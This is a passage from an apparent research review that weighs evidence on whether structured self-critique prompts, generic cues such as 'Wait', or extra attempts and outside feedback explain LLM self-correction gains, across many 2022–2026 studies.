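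The results are also less encouraging for ordinary scaffolds. Someone who pastes five numbered steps into a conversation is using the version that keeps the draft in view, which did worse on every task. The stronger version requires a program to run the check in a separate conversation, which no wording of the steps can do. A check also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about specialised fields such as engineering, where the method may confirm a wrong answer.

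### Removing the reason or the suggestion

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent effect of removing a step. Its system first writes criteria suited to the question and answer. For each criterion, a second model then scores the answer, explains the score, suggests a change, and rewrites the answer. The suggestion has to be concrete enough to carry out, such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion. GPT-5 then scores both answers on the same criterion, and the rewrite counts as an improvement if it scores higher.

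The full version improved 73.5% of answers, compared with 60.5% without the reason and 61.6% without the suggestion. A version that went straight to the rewrite, with no score, reason or suggestion, improved 62.4%.

The versions with two of the three fields did slightly worse than the version with none. If the benefit came simply from writing more before the rewrite, they should have done better. The reason and the suggestion seem to have helped only in combination, perhaps because a diagnosis is of little use without a plan for fixing the problem, and such a plan is unreliable if the problem hasn't been diagnosed. A researcher who added only a score and a reason, or only a score and a suggestion, to the bare rewrite would have concluded that the additions were useless. In the smartphone trial of therapy skills, by contrast, each skill worked alone and adding a second brought little.

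However, Du and colleagues removed these fields from the examples used to train the model, not from a prompt, and so compared four differently trained models. The results show that examples containing both a reason and a suggestion are good for training a model to rewrite answers. They are only indirect evidence about what happens when someone deletes "give your reasons" from an instruction to a model that can already give reasons.

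Two other features of the experiment make the 12-point drop hard to interpret. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so the full version may have scored well partly because it had learned more of GPT-5's habits. Also, Qwen2.5-7B with none of this training improved 69.5% of answers when given the same kind of criteria, more than any of the three reduced versions did. The ablation used a different, smaller model, so the comparison is loose, but training on incomplete examples may have made the reduced versions worse than no training would have. Full training raised Qwen2.5-7B by only about four points, to 73.2%.

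### Eight kinds of reflection

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) appears to be the most complete test of separate steps. Renze and Guven gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams, covering subjects from medicine to law. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it explain its mistake, list keywords for the type of error, solve the problem again, write instructions for next time, and give general advice. They then blanked out the answer throughout this text and had the model retry the question with either one part of it or all of it.

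Two further conditions set the lower and upper bounds. In the first, the model was told only that its first answer was wrong. In the second, it was given all the text, including the correct answer. GPT-4 scored 78.6% on its first attempt, which left 214 wrong answers to retry. The last column of the table averages the published scores of all nine models.

| What the model saw before retrying | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 errors repaired | Average gain over the bare notice (points) |
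|---|---|---|---|
| Only a notice that it was wrong | 82.7% | 41 | n/a |
| Keywords | 83.2% | 46 | 1.6 |
| General advice | 84.0% | 54 | 2.0 |
| Instructions | 84.9% | 63 | 2.5 |
| Explanation of the mistake | 87.6% | 90 | 6.5 |
| Worked solution | 92.5% | 139 | 8.4 |
| All of these | 93.2% | 146 | 10.0 |
| All of these, answer left in | 97.1% | 185 | 18.0 |

On a favourable reading, this is what the named-steps view predicts. In every condition, the model learned that its first answer was wrong and got a second attempt, yet some kinds of reflection helped much more than others. GPT-4 corrected more than twice as many of its errors with an explanation as it did when told only that its answer was wrong.

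However, the models wrote their reflections with the correct answer in front of them, and blanking out the answer doesn't remove everything they worked out from it. The sample problem in Renze and Guven's prompt asks for the number of letters in "Ames" multiplied by the number in "Iowa". With the answer blanked out, the worked solution still includes the step of multiplying four by four. Renze and Guven acknowledge this indirect leakage, and the ranking in the table follows it closely. Worked solutions leak the most and help the most, while keywords and general advice leak the least and add only about two points on average to the bare notice. More than half of that gain comes from one older model, Llama 2 70B. Without it, keywords and general advice each add less than one point.

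The models also wrote the explanation, keywords, solution, instructions and advice together in response to a single prompt, and Renze and Guven divided up the text afterwards to create the conditions. The experiment therefore compares pieces of text that a model can read before a second attempt. It can't show what would happen if a model wrote only an explanation or only a list of keywords.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is an exception. It scored 81.3% after the bare notice and 81.5% after reading all its reflections, so the extra text barely helped. It reached 97.2% with the answer left in, so it could use the text when the text contained the answer. The blanking procedure often removed more than the answer itself, and it may have removed more from Gemini's reflections than from other models'. If it did not, Gemini's reflections contained little that helped.

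The gains over the first attempt are also hard to interpret because the models retried only wrong answers, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment with the answer key, so their scores could not fall. Renze and Guven report that every kind of reflection significantly beat the first attempt, but under this rule even random guessing would have beaten it. Questions like these usually have four or five options, so ruling out the rejected option and guessing among the rest would correct a quarter to a third of the errors, or roughly 54 to 71 of GPT-4's 214. GPT-4 did worse than that after the bare notice or the keywords, and about as well after the advice or the instructions. The sample retry prompt doesn't include the model's earlier choice, so the model may sometimes have picked the same wrong option again.

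Without an answer key, the model has to review its right answers too. The result then depends on both the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that critique makes right) and the keep rate (the share of right answers that remain right). GPT-4 started with 786 right answers. If it had reviewed those and made just over 5% of them wrong, it would have lost everything it gained from the bare notice. Huang and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers, which suggests that losses of this size are realistic.

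### Separating a step from the information in it

Lee and colleagues found an even larger effect of telling a model what to check. Their test has 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. With plain requests to refine, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% by its fifth answer. When the prompt included the checklist, it reached 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B stayed below 5% with plain requests and reached 48.2% with the checklist. In a related experiment, models were given only half of the requirements. They fixed most of the faults under those requirements but still struggled with the rest.

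This fits the claim that models can repair a fault once something directs them to it. But most of the checklists came from reference answers, so the items can reveal what a good answer contains. In the time-zone example, an item might be "Does the answer count France's overseas territories?" That question would lead the model to fix the error far more reliably than "List the assumptions your answer depends on", but only someone who already knew the answer could have written the question.

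An account of where its reasoning went wrong can help a model more than the right answer does. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes a test on questions that a model had persistently failed. Telling the model that its answer was wrong led to few corrections, and adding the correct answer led to hardly any more. A step-by-step critique led to several times as many. This counts in favour of detailed critique, but the model was given the critique, and producing one is the hard part of self-critique.

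We can reasonably sort the evidence by whether someone could have written the step without knowing the answer. Renze and Guven's worked solutions and Lee and colleagues' checklists could not have been written that way, so their large effects show mainly that information matters. Chain-of-Verification's check questions, hidden draft and explicit comparison all came from the model's own resources, and they are the clearest case in which the form of a step made a difference. The sentiment task in Self-Refine probably belongs in the same group. The critique stage that Bilal and colleagues removed also didn't require knowing the answer, but its effect was small and they did not separate it from the effect of extra computation. CriticGen shows that reasons and suggestions matter in training, but not whether they help in a prompt.

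The cases that pass the test are some evidence that particular steps matter, mostly for factual errors and mostly in models from 2023. But none of them compared a scaffold with an equally long prompt without the named steps, and some studies that made matched comparisons found no effect.

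## The case that any reflection does as well

Two studies from 2026 give some support to the view that any prompt to reflect does as well as a structured one. Both come close to dismantling trials, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. In both studies, the parts that most resemble a scaffold added no measurable benefit.

### Five questions about a forecast

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, had Llama-3.3-70B forecast whether armed conflicts would escalate, meaning that deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. For each case, the model received 60 days of data, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the predictions of two statistical models. The 310 cases came in equal numbers from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, and the conflict escalated in 65 cases.

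In one condition the model gave a forecast and stopped. In the other five it reviewed its forecast once, with different amounts of guidance:

- Free reflection: the model had no set questions to answer.
- Five questions: it answered questions about how much evidence it had, how recent the evidence was, whether the statistical models agreed, what the counter-argument was, and where the forecast was weak.
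- Questions and labels: it also chose from a list of seven states, such as "conflicting sources" or "low-quality data", but every choice except "confident" led to the same follow-up instruction.
- Random follow-up: each kind of uncertainty had its own follow-up instruction, but the program picked the kind at random.
- Matched follow-up: the model picked the kind itself and received the instruction that went with it. "Conflicting sources", for example, led to a source-by-source comparison.

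The five questions are close to the scaffold in the time-zone example, down to the search for evidence against the answer.

The main measure was again F1, which combines precision (P), the share of predicted escalations that happened, with recall (R), the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so F1 is high only if both are high. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that never predicted escalation would be right 79% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

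| Condition | F1 | Escalations predicted, of 65 | False alarms, of 245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.278 | 25 | 90 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | 33 | 124 |
| Five questions | 0.296 | 33 | 125 |
| Questions and labels | 0.304 | 33 | 119 |
| Random follow-up | 0.338 | 38 | 122 |
| Matched follow-up | 0.379 | 44 | 123 |

(The counts follow from the published F1 and recall.)

The five questions made no difference to the score, with a 95% confidence interval for their effect of −0.041 to 0.040. The two conditions gave different forecasts in 43 cases, and the forecast was right in 22 of them with free reflection and in 21 with the five questions. Labels for the kinds of uncertainty added only 0.008.

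Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that a diagnosis helps only when it changes what the model does next. That would support a version of the named-steps view, and it resembles CriticGen's finding that a reason and a suggestion helped only together. But the evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that the questions did nothing. On Llama, none of the reported tests between reviewing conditions reached significance. The p-value was 0.497 for random follow-up against the five questions, and 0.714 for matched against random follow-up. By the study's own estimate, the second comparison had a power of 7.4%, so about one such study in fourteen would detect a real difference of the size observed. The only difference that might be significant was between matched follow-up and no review at all, where one method put the gain between 0.020 and 0.185 but another gave a p-value of 0.202.

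The gain from matched follow-up also came mostly from two countries. F1 rose from 0.154 with the five questions to 0.353 with matched follow-up in Myanmar, and from 0.091 to 0.500 in Ukraine, but by less than 0.03 in each of the other three countries. Myanmar had only eight escalations. On 300 cases from 12 other countries, matched follow-up had an F1 of 0.280 and the five questions had an F1 of 0.290.

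In a single run on GPT-4o, F1 was 0.028 with no review, 0.272 with the five questions, 0.304 with labels, 0.345 with random follow-up and 0.328 with matched follow-up. Labels again made no significant difference (p = 0.773), while random follow-up scored significantly higher than both the five questions (p = 0.025) and the labels (p = 0.018). Nemkova and Indukuri treat this as confirmation that varied actions help. But the program had picked the diagnoses at random, so the result is weak evidence that diagnosis itself is useful.

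Random follow-up's higher F1 may not be a gain. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares how often two methods are right on the same cases. The published scores imply that random follow-up was right in about 162 of the 310 cases and the five questions in about 187. Random follow-up predicted escalation far more often, which raised its F1 but also produced many more false alarms. So the significant difference in correctness seems to favour the five questions. The paper is also inconsistent about this run. It lists as a limitation that GPT-4o never received the labels condition, but its results include a GPT-4o score for that condition.

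The null result for the five questions has a different weakness, which is that Llama showed very little skill for them to improve. With the questions, it predicted escalation in 158 cases and was right in 33, or 21%, which is also the share of all cases that escalated. Tossing a coin for each case would give an expected F1 of about 0.30, and always predicting escalation would give 0.35, higher than every condition except matched follow-up. Llama's stated confidence was no more informative. After rescaling, all six conditions had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of about 0.166, which is what giving every case a 21% chance would score.

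Free reflection and the five questions therefore tied at roughly the level of chance, which is poor evidence that they work equally well. The exception was a group of 29 cases in which the data pointed clearly towards escalation, where F1 rose from 0.682 with no review to 0.792 with free reflection and 0.816 with the five questions. This fits the view that reflection helps and its form hardly matters, but 29 cases are too few to establish it.

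### A procedure reduced to its headings

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a much longer scaffold for writing computer programs. The scaffold is a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that a user loads before giving a model its task. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that a scientific claim gains its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. The skill tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture, devise the most severe tests it can, estimate how severe they are, and revise the program before answering.

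İşcan built the skill up in stages. The first version had no skill, and the second had only the skill's headings. The third added a numbered procedure, the fourth a formula for scoring the severity of a test, and the fifth was the full skill. A placebo prompt of similar length gave general advice on good programming without mentioning refutation. A seventh version told the model to look for confirmation instead.

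To test four of the versions objectively, the models wrote short Python programs for up to 164 problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed an automatic test suite, which averaged about 764 tests per problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model that runs on a laptop, had eight attempts at each problem and succeeded if any of them was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each of 163 problems.

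| Version | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full skill | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Placebo | 54.3% | 96.9% |

On the small model, the headings alone did as well as the full skill of nearly 5,000 tokens. Each version solved 93 problems, including 12 that the other missed. The placebo scored 2.4 points lower, a gap chance could easily produce. On Sonnet, the placebo scored slightly higher, but no difference was significant.

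This is a better null result than the one from the conflict forecasts, because something in these prompts clearly worked. The headings raised the small model's success by 22 points compared with no skill. The 95% interval for the full skill's advantage over the headings runs from −6.1 to 6.1 points, so the full skill is unlikely to have added more than about a quarter of the headings' gain.

It is less clear that the 22 points came from reflection. With one attempt and no skill, the small model solved 5.5% of the problems, compared with 37.2% with the full skill. The grading program failed any attempt in which it couldn't find a function in the model's output. The headings-only version kept the skill's instructions on how to present the output, so some of the gain may have come from the model returning its code in a form the grader could read. İşcan does not report how many attempts failed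 this way, or how the headings-only version and the placebo did with a single attempt.

The skill also came before the model's first answer, so most of the experiment tested planning and self-criticism within one response. Only one part had the model review finished work. The small model rated its own eight programs using the skill's criteria, and its top-rated program was correct 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a program drawn at random. In 60% of cases the model chose the program at the same position in the list, which suggests that its choice depended little on the code.

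### A judge that rewarded the headings

İşcan also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses out of 20 against written criteria, and the results were very different. The average grade rose at every stage, from 4.6 with no skill to 9.1 with headings, 13.2 with the numbered procedure, 14.0 with the severity formula and 14.4 with the full skill. Anyone relying on these grades would have concluded that each component helped, and that the numbered procedure helped a great deal.

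As a check, İşcan gave the judge a dummy response that contained the skill's severity terms as labels but no code or procedure. It received 10 out of 20, more than double the average for real responses written without the skill. The judge gave almost the same grades when it repeated the task, so it was rewarding the vocabulary consistently.

The grades came from only three hand-written cases, so the exact averages don't matter much. But the dummy response is a serious warning about studies in which one model judges another's work. A scaffold makes a response look more careful by having it list assumptions and answer objections, and a judge may give credit for that appearance. The CriticGen results depended on such a judge. It scored rewritten answers rather than the critiques, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

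### Revision without a critique

In 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, examined a simpler version of the question. It described a way to train a model to be less harmful, in which the model criticises its own response according to a written principle and then revises it. The researchers compared this with asking for the revision directly, using a separate model trained on human preferences to score the results for harmlessness. Critiques improved the scores of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for larger ones.

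Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses, which is hard to explain if revision depends on a correct diagnosis. The researchers kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The result differs from the one Bilal and colleagues reported for mathematics, where the model got slightly fewer answers right without the critique. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can make a response less harmful by removing anything questionable, without identifying exactly what was wrong, but fixing a calculation requires correcting the particular step that is wrong. The revision request also asked for harmful content to be removed, so even without a critique the model had more guidance than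 a general request to reconsider would give.

### "Wait", "hmm" and other cue words

A request to reflect can be as short as one word. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested what makes models correct errors. It put each error in the user's message in one condition, and in the other it put the same error in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it but does not apply that knowledge to its own answer.

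Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from its own error. The average for 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the models' average accuracy on three sets of questions.

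| Questions | No cue | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 49.9% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school maths (1,313) | 18.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder maths (448) | 20.0% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

None of these words specifies what kind of error to look for. Moving the error into the user's message worked about as well, and it doesn't specify the kind of error either. Both results suggest that the models could already check the answer and needed only a cue to do so.

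Tsui traces the problem to training. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hmm", while in two large sets generated by reasoning models it contained 30 and 170. Training one model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning set reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" also brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

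Tsui's experiment is the best evidence for the idea behind generic reflection, but every answer in it contained an error, so it can't measure how often a self-critique prompt makes models abandon correct answers, a problem that Huang and colleagues had found. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to fix. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them.

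The choice of cue word also mattered. On grade-school maths, "Wait" led to a score 18 points higher than "But" did, a large gap for two words that both signal a change of direction. Tsui did not try a neutral word, so some of the benefit may have come from making the model continue after it would otherwise have stopped.

A reasoning model seems to be less sensitive to which word is used. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted a cue into the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model whenever its confidence fell sharply. They generated 64 answers to each question in four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy was 67.1% with "wait", 66.9% with "Wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively". Changing a capital letter made about as much difference as changing the word, even though "alternatively"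 suggests trying a new approach and "wait" suggests checking the work. This comparison had no neutral word either, so it can't show whether any of the cues helped.

### Cue words against longer prompts

Only one of these studies, *HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), compared a bare cue with fuller instructions to reflect. It tested the cue "Wait", as well as a set of ten self-reflection prompts and a set of emotional messages that alternated between encouragement and criticism. One message expressed fear about the consequences of a wrong answer, and another expressed surprise that the model was struggling. If a model's first answers were wrong, it had up to four more rounds of ten new answers each. A checker with access to the right answer ended the process as soon as one of the ten was correct.

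Longer self-reflection prompts had no consistent advantage over the single word "Wait". Across seven models and six sets of questions, "Wait" scored higher in 20 comparisons, lower in 17, and tied in five. The differences depended heavily on the model. On graduate-level science questions, "Wait" scored almost 14 points higher than the self-reflection prompts with Gemma 3 12B, but about 7 points lower with Claude 4 Sonnet.

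The emotional messages beat both self-reflection and "Wait" in 37 of the 42 comparisons, which counts against the claim that any reflection does as well. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 56.9% with emotional messages, 46.1% with self-reflection and 41.3% with "Wait". Two prompts to try again can therefore produce quite different results. But the emotional messages contained no named steps, so these results don't support the scaffold either.

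One explanation is that the checker needed only one right answer out of ten, so a prompt that made the answers more varied would score higher even if no single answer became more reliable. The emotional messages changed in tone from round to round, which may have produced that variety. This advantage remains even though Pinto and colleagues gave every method the same number of answers per round. Someone without an answer key who has to choose one of the ten might benefit much less.

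### How a tie can mislead

A defender of named steps can accept all these results and still deny that the steps are useless, partly on statistical grounds. In the conflict study, reviewing the forecast raised F1 by only about 0.02, while the interval for the effect of the five questions reached 0.04 in each direction. The study could therefore have missed an effect large enough to double the benefit of reflection or cancel it. Component trials of psychotherapy had the same problem.

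Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve. Without any skill, it failed only eight of İşcan's 163 problems. Solving all eight would have raised its score by 4.9 points, just short of the 5-point improvement that İşcan had set in advance as the criterion for success. İşcan accepts that the result shows little about whether the skill can help a strong model. The model also ran inside Claude Code, a programming tool that may add its own instructions, so even the runs without a skill may have had some scaffolding.

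Reasoning models may gain little from prompts to reflect, because they already reflect more than they need to. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in such models' internal activity that distinguishes reflection from other reasoning, and suppressed it while the models worked. On grade-school maths, this shortened the reasoning of QwQ-32B by 32% and lowered its accuracy by only 0.14 points. A 14-billion-parameter model used 43% fewer tokens and lost 0.08 points. An 8-billion-parameter model lost more on harder problems, at 3.8 points. If removing much of a model's reflection hardly changes its accuracy, two prompts that ask for still more reflection will probably perform about equally well, whatever they contain.

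İşcan used a tiny model to avoid the ceiling, reasoning that a real effect should be easiest to see where there is most room to improve. That holds only if the model can use the help. A model with half a billion parameters may be able to follow a set of headings but not a procedure of nearly 5,000 tokens that requires it to estimate the severity of its own tests. Sonnet could probably follow the procedure but had almost nothing to gain from it. A model between the two, or a strong model on much harder problems, would be a more informative test, but İşcan tried neither. Smaller models can also benefit more than larger ones, as in *Constitutional AI*, where only the smaller models gained from writing a critique.

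The full skill was also at a disadvantage because it tells the model to rely on outside tools, such as a program that runs tests, and the experiment graded the model's code without letting the model run any. İşcan suggests that the skill may have failed because it named severe tests without carrying them out, and planned a successor that would run them.

The most important reply is that the simpler prompts still contained some structure. In the "free reflection" condition of the conflict study, the model still had to say what kind of uncertainty it faced. İşcan's headings name the steps, and a model that reads a heading about refutation may not need a paragraph explaining how to look for one. The placebo's advice on good programming is also a scaffold, with different but sensible content.

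These comparisons therefore support a narrower claim than "any reflection does as well". A scaffold's particular contents seem to matter little as long as the model receives some reasonable structure, and most of the detail under the headings may be unnecessary. Neither ablation compared a scaffold with a bare "please reconsider". Pinto and colleagues came closest to doing so and found that neither "Wait" nor longer instructions were consistently better, but in their experiment a checker picked out the right answers.

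Such ties would also appear if reflection had little to do with the gain. In İşcan's experiment, the small model without a skill scored 5.5% with one attempt and 34.8% with eight. The extra attempts added 29 points, more than the headings, the placebo or the full skill added on top of them.

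## The case that the gain comes from extra attempts and outside information

In addition to a critique, a critique loop gives a model further attempts at the question and, in many experiments, some information about whether its answer was right. The third view is that these two advantages explain the whole gain.

### What extra attempts are worth

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, one for the draft and two in each round for a critique and a rewrite. If the last answer is better than the first, the critiques may have helped, but so may the extra computation, since the whole process uses about seven times as much as the draft alone. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) therefore compares such loops with self-consistency, a method that has the model answer the question several times from scratch, with some randomness in its output, and takes the most common answer.

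Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a certain yes-or-no question correctly. If it makes seven independent attempts, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to k = 7.

For p = 0.6 this comes to 0.71, a gain of 11 points without reflection. For p = 0.4 it comes to 0.29, because voting favours whichever answer the model already gives more often. In the time-zone example, if the model answers Russia more often than not, the vote would probably go to Russia however many attempts it made.

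If an outside checker can recognise a right answer, only one of the seven attempts needs to be correct, so the model with p = 0.4 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁷, or about 0.97. Information about correctness can therefore improve results far more than extra attempts alone.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* tested models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and found that Self-Refine and Reflexion both performed worse than repeated sampling when the methods used the same number of tokens. These models are small, and larger ones may write better critiques.

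"Equal computation" can also mean several things. Bilal and colleagues estimate the computation in each call as 2P(T_in + T_out), where P is the number of parameters and T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes. Counting the tokens it reads raises the estimate more for a critique than for a fresh attempt, because only the critique prompt includes the draft. Bilal and colleagues use these estimates to weigh their method's gains against its extra computation. That is better than ignoring the computation, but a gain per unit of computation doesn't show what the model would have achieved by using the same computation to generate more solutions.

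### Answer keys, votes and better first prompts

The argument dates from 2023, when Huang and colleagues traced several reported successes of self-correction to other causes. One was the use of an answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on 100 questions that require combining several facts rose from 49% to 59%. Without it, accuracy was still 49% after one round of revision and fell to 43% after two. The key acted as an outside checker, like the one in the calculation above. Renze and Guven also used outside information about correctness when they had models retry only wrong answers.

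Huang and colleagues also compared voting with multi-agent debate, a form of critique in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The comparison gave both methods the same number of model responses. On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated per problem | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
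| 3 | n/a | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on a single answer and looked slightly better than a vote among three answers. But it needed six answers, and a vote among six did better. Expanding the vote from three answers to six added almost three points, while a second round of debate added nothing. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is a way of reaching agreement among several attempts, and that counting votes does this better.

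They did not run this comparison for a single model criticising its own work, but their other results suggest that voting would have done better. After one round of self-critique, which used three calls, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on the same problems, slightly below its first answers. A vote among three answers from a slightly older version of the model scored 82.5%.

Information can also enter through the prompts. In one of the original Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write text using a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, seven calls raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then wrote a drafting prompt that stated the requirements more clearly, and the model scored 81.8% in a single call. Adding the self-correction loop after this prompt lowered the score to 75.1%. The loop had seemed to help because its later prompts explained the task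 better than the first one did.

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues turned such complaints into rules for a fair test. To show that a model can correct itself, an experiment has to start from the best answer the model could have given with the same resources. Using a search engine only during correction breaks this rule, since the model could have searched before drafting. Running code only during correction is acceptable, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. To show that self-correction is worth using, an experiment has to compare it with strong alternatives such as voting.

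By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as Chain-of-Verification's lists, where the model can check each item separately. They also found that correction worked with reliable outside feedback. Their main analysis covers work up to May 2024, so it does not include the later gains that Stav and colleagues reported.

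### Failed tests against fresh attempts

Most experiments with outside feedback give the model its failed answer, the evidence of failure and an instruction to try again together. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated these three elements. The study used three small programming models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 cases. Each case paired a model with a problem on which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed.

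In every condition the model wrote four new programs. A case counted as solved if at least one program passed both the ordinary tests and another set that never appeared in any prompt. "Failed tests" in the table means up to six example inputs on which the earlier program gave the wrong output. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general remarks about programming requirements.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved, of 290 |
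|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Its failing program and the failed tests | 26 |
| Only a notice that its solution had failed | 23 |
| Only the failed tests | 15 |
| Its failing program and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Only its failing program | 8 |

(All the prompts that showed a failing program also included the notice of failure.)

The content of the feedback mattered. The model solved 22 cases with real test results that it did not solve with the placebo, while the reverse was true for seven, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But the test results only made up for the harm of showing the model its own failing program, which had cut the number of solved cases from 26 to 8. The model did just as well when it saw neither the program nor the test results.

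The model solved almost as many cases with the notice of failure alone as with the plain problem, so the notice doesn't explain the harm. The remaining explanations are the failing program itself and the length it added, which made those prompts about three times as long as the plain problem. İşcan suggests that the model may anchor on the failing program and write something close to it. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their model checked facts better with its draft left out of the prompt.

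Feedback and blind resampling each solved 26 cases, but that doesn't prove they are equally good. Each solved 20 cases that the other missed, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 4.4 percentage points, which is wide when both solved only 9% of cases. However, the choice of cases put blind resampling at a disadvantage, because each model had already failed these problems in eight blind attempts. Blind resampling still solved as many cases as feedback did, with much shorter prompts.

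The advantage of real test results over the placebo is also less certain than it looks from the p-value alone. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the model solved two more with the placebo than with real results. İşcan then tested 69 near misses, where the failing program already passed at least a third of the ordinary tests and feedback seemed most likely to help. With real test results, the model solved six more cases than with blind resampling (p = 0.073) but one more than with the placebo. With a richer version of the feedback, which showed what the program had done when it ran, the model also solved one more case than with that version's placebo.

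The models in this study never wrote a critique, so the study tests outside information and extra attempts directly but self-critique only indirectly. The models are also small, and may be unable to use feedback from a failed test that a larger model would use easily.

### The same errors in prompts and in weights

One could object that a prompt is a poor way to teach a small model about its errors. In a July follow-up, *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) also tried training. Every condition again allowed four programs per problem.

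On 40 difficult problems, the model solved 10 with prompts that contained real information about errors and 12 with a placebo that had the same form but lacked that information. İşcan also tested training by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model. With an adapter trained on real errors, the model solved 8 problems, the same number as without an adapter. It solved 10 with an adapter trained on errors that İşcan had deliberately assigned to the wrong problems.

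Differences of two problems could easily be due to chance, so the placebos probably weren't better. The study did not test whether the conditions were equivalent, and it is too small to rule out a useful effect. It also counted only the ordinary tests, leaving the hidden ones for later. In the June study, blind resampling passed the ordinary tests in 42 cases, but only 26 of those also passed the hidden tests, so some of the July successes may be faulty programs.

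İşcan also withdrew an earlier result from the same research programme. A method for allocating a limited number of attempts had seemed to gain 6.0 percentage points, but the gain disappeared once both sides of the comparison had the same number of attempts. According to the third view, much of the research on critique has the same flaw of comparing unequal numbers of attempts.

### A checklist that changed one answer

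In *ReFlect*, Fan Huang (2026) tested a prompt much closer to the scaffold in the time-zone example. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each worked on 60 long problems, ten from each of six areas, including competition maths, household planning and financial questions. In one condition, the model stopped every three steps to complete a five-point checklist on the state of its work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and what to do next.

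The checklist changed none of Llama's answers and one of Qwen's 60, which was wrong both before and after. In each of the six areas, either answering directly or using a standard agent loop without the checklist did at least as well. Fan Huang examined 100 of Qwen's completed checklists and found 90 to be formulaic. A typical one listed no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and ended with a decision to continue, which is how the scaffold failed in the time-zone example.

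Llama's result is weaker evidence about the checklist's content, because 85% of its runs contained no properly completed checklist. The format also caused new problems for Llama, which fell into repetitive loops in 23% of its checklist runs and hit the length limit in a quarter of them. With 60 problems per model, Qwen's true rate of changed answers could be as high as about 9%.

Because the pilot had no condition with a generic instruction to reconsider, it can't show whether the five-point checklist did worse than such an instruction, or whether these models would have ignored any request to reflect in the middle of a task. It is evidence against this checklist in these two models, but only weak evidence about whether named steps help in general.

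Fan Huang also built a much more elaborate system, in which a program kept a record of the model's goals, assumptions and evidence. Four "reflective operators" could inspect that record, tidy it, correct it or explore alternatives. On 300 problems, the full system averaged 15.0% over the two models, the same as answering directly. A version without the operators averaged 16.7%.

The system failed to extract any evidence from the model's reasoning on 84% of problems, so the operators ran on at most 5% of steps. Removing them seemed to show that they were useless, but it was a weak test of whether they help when they do run.

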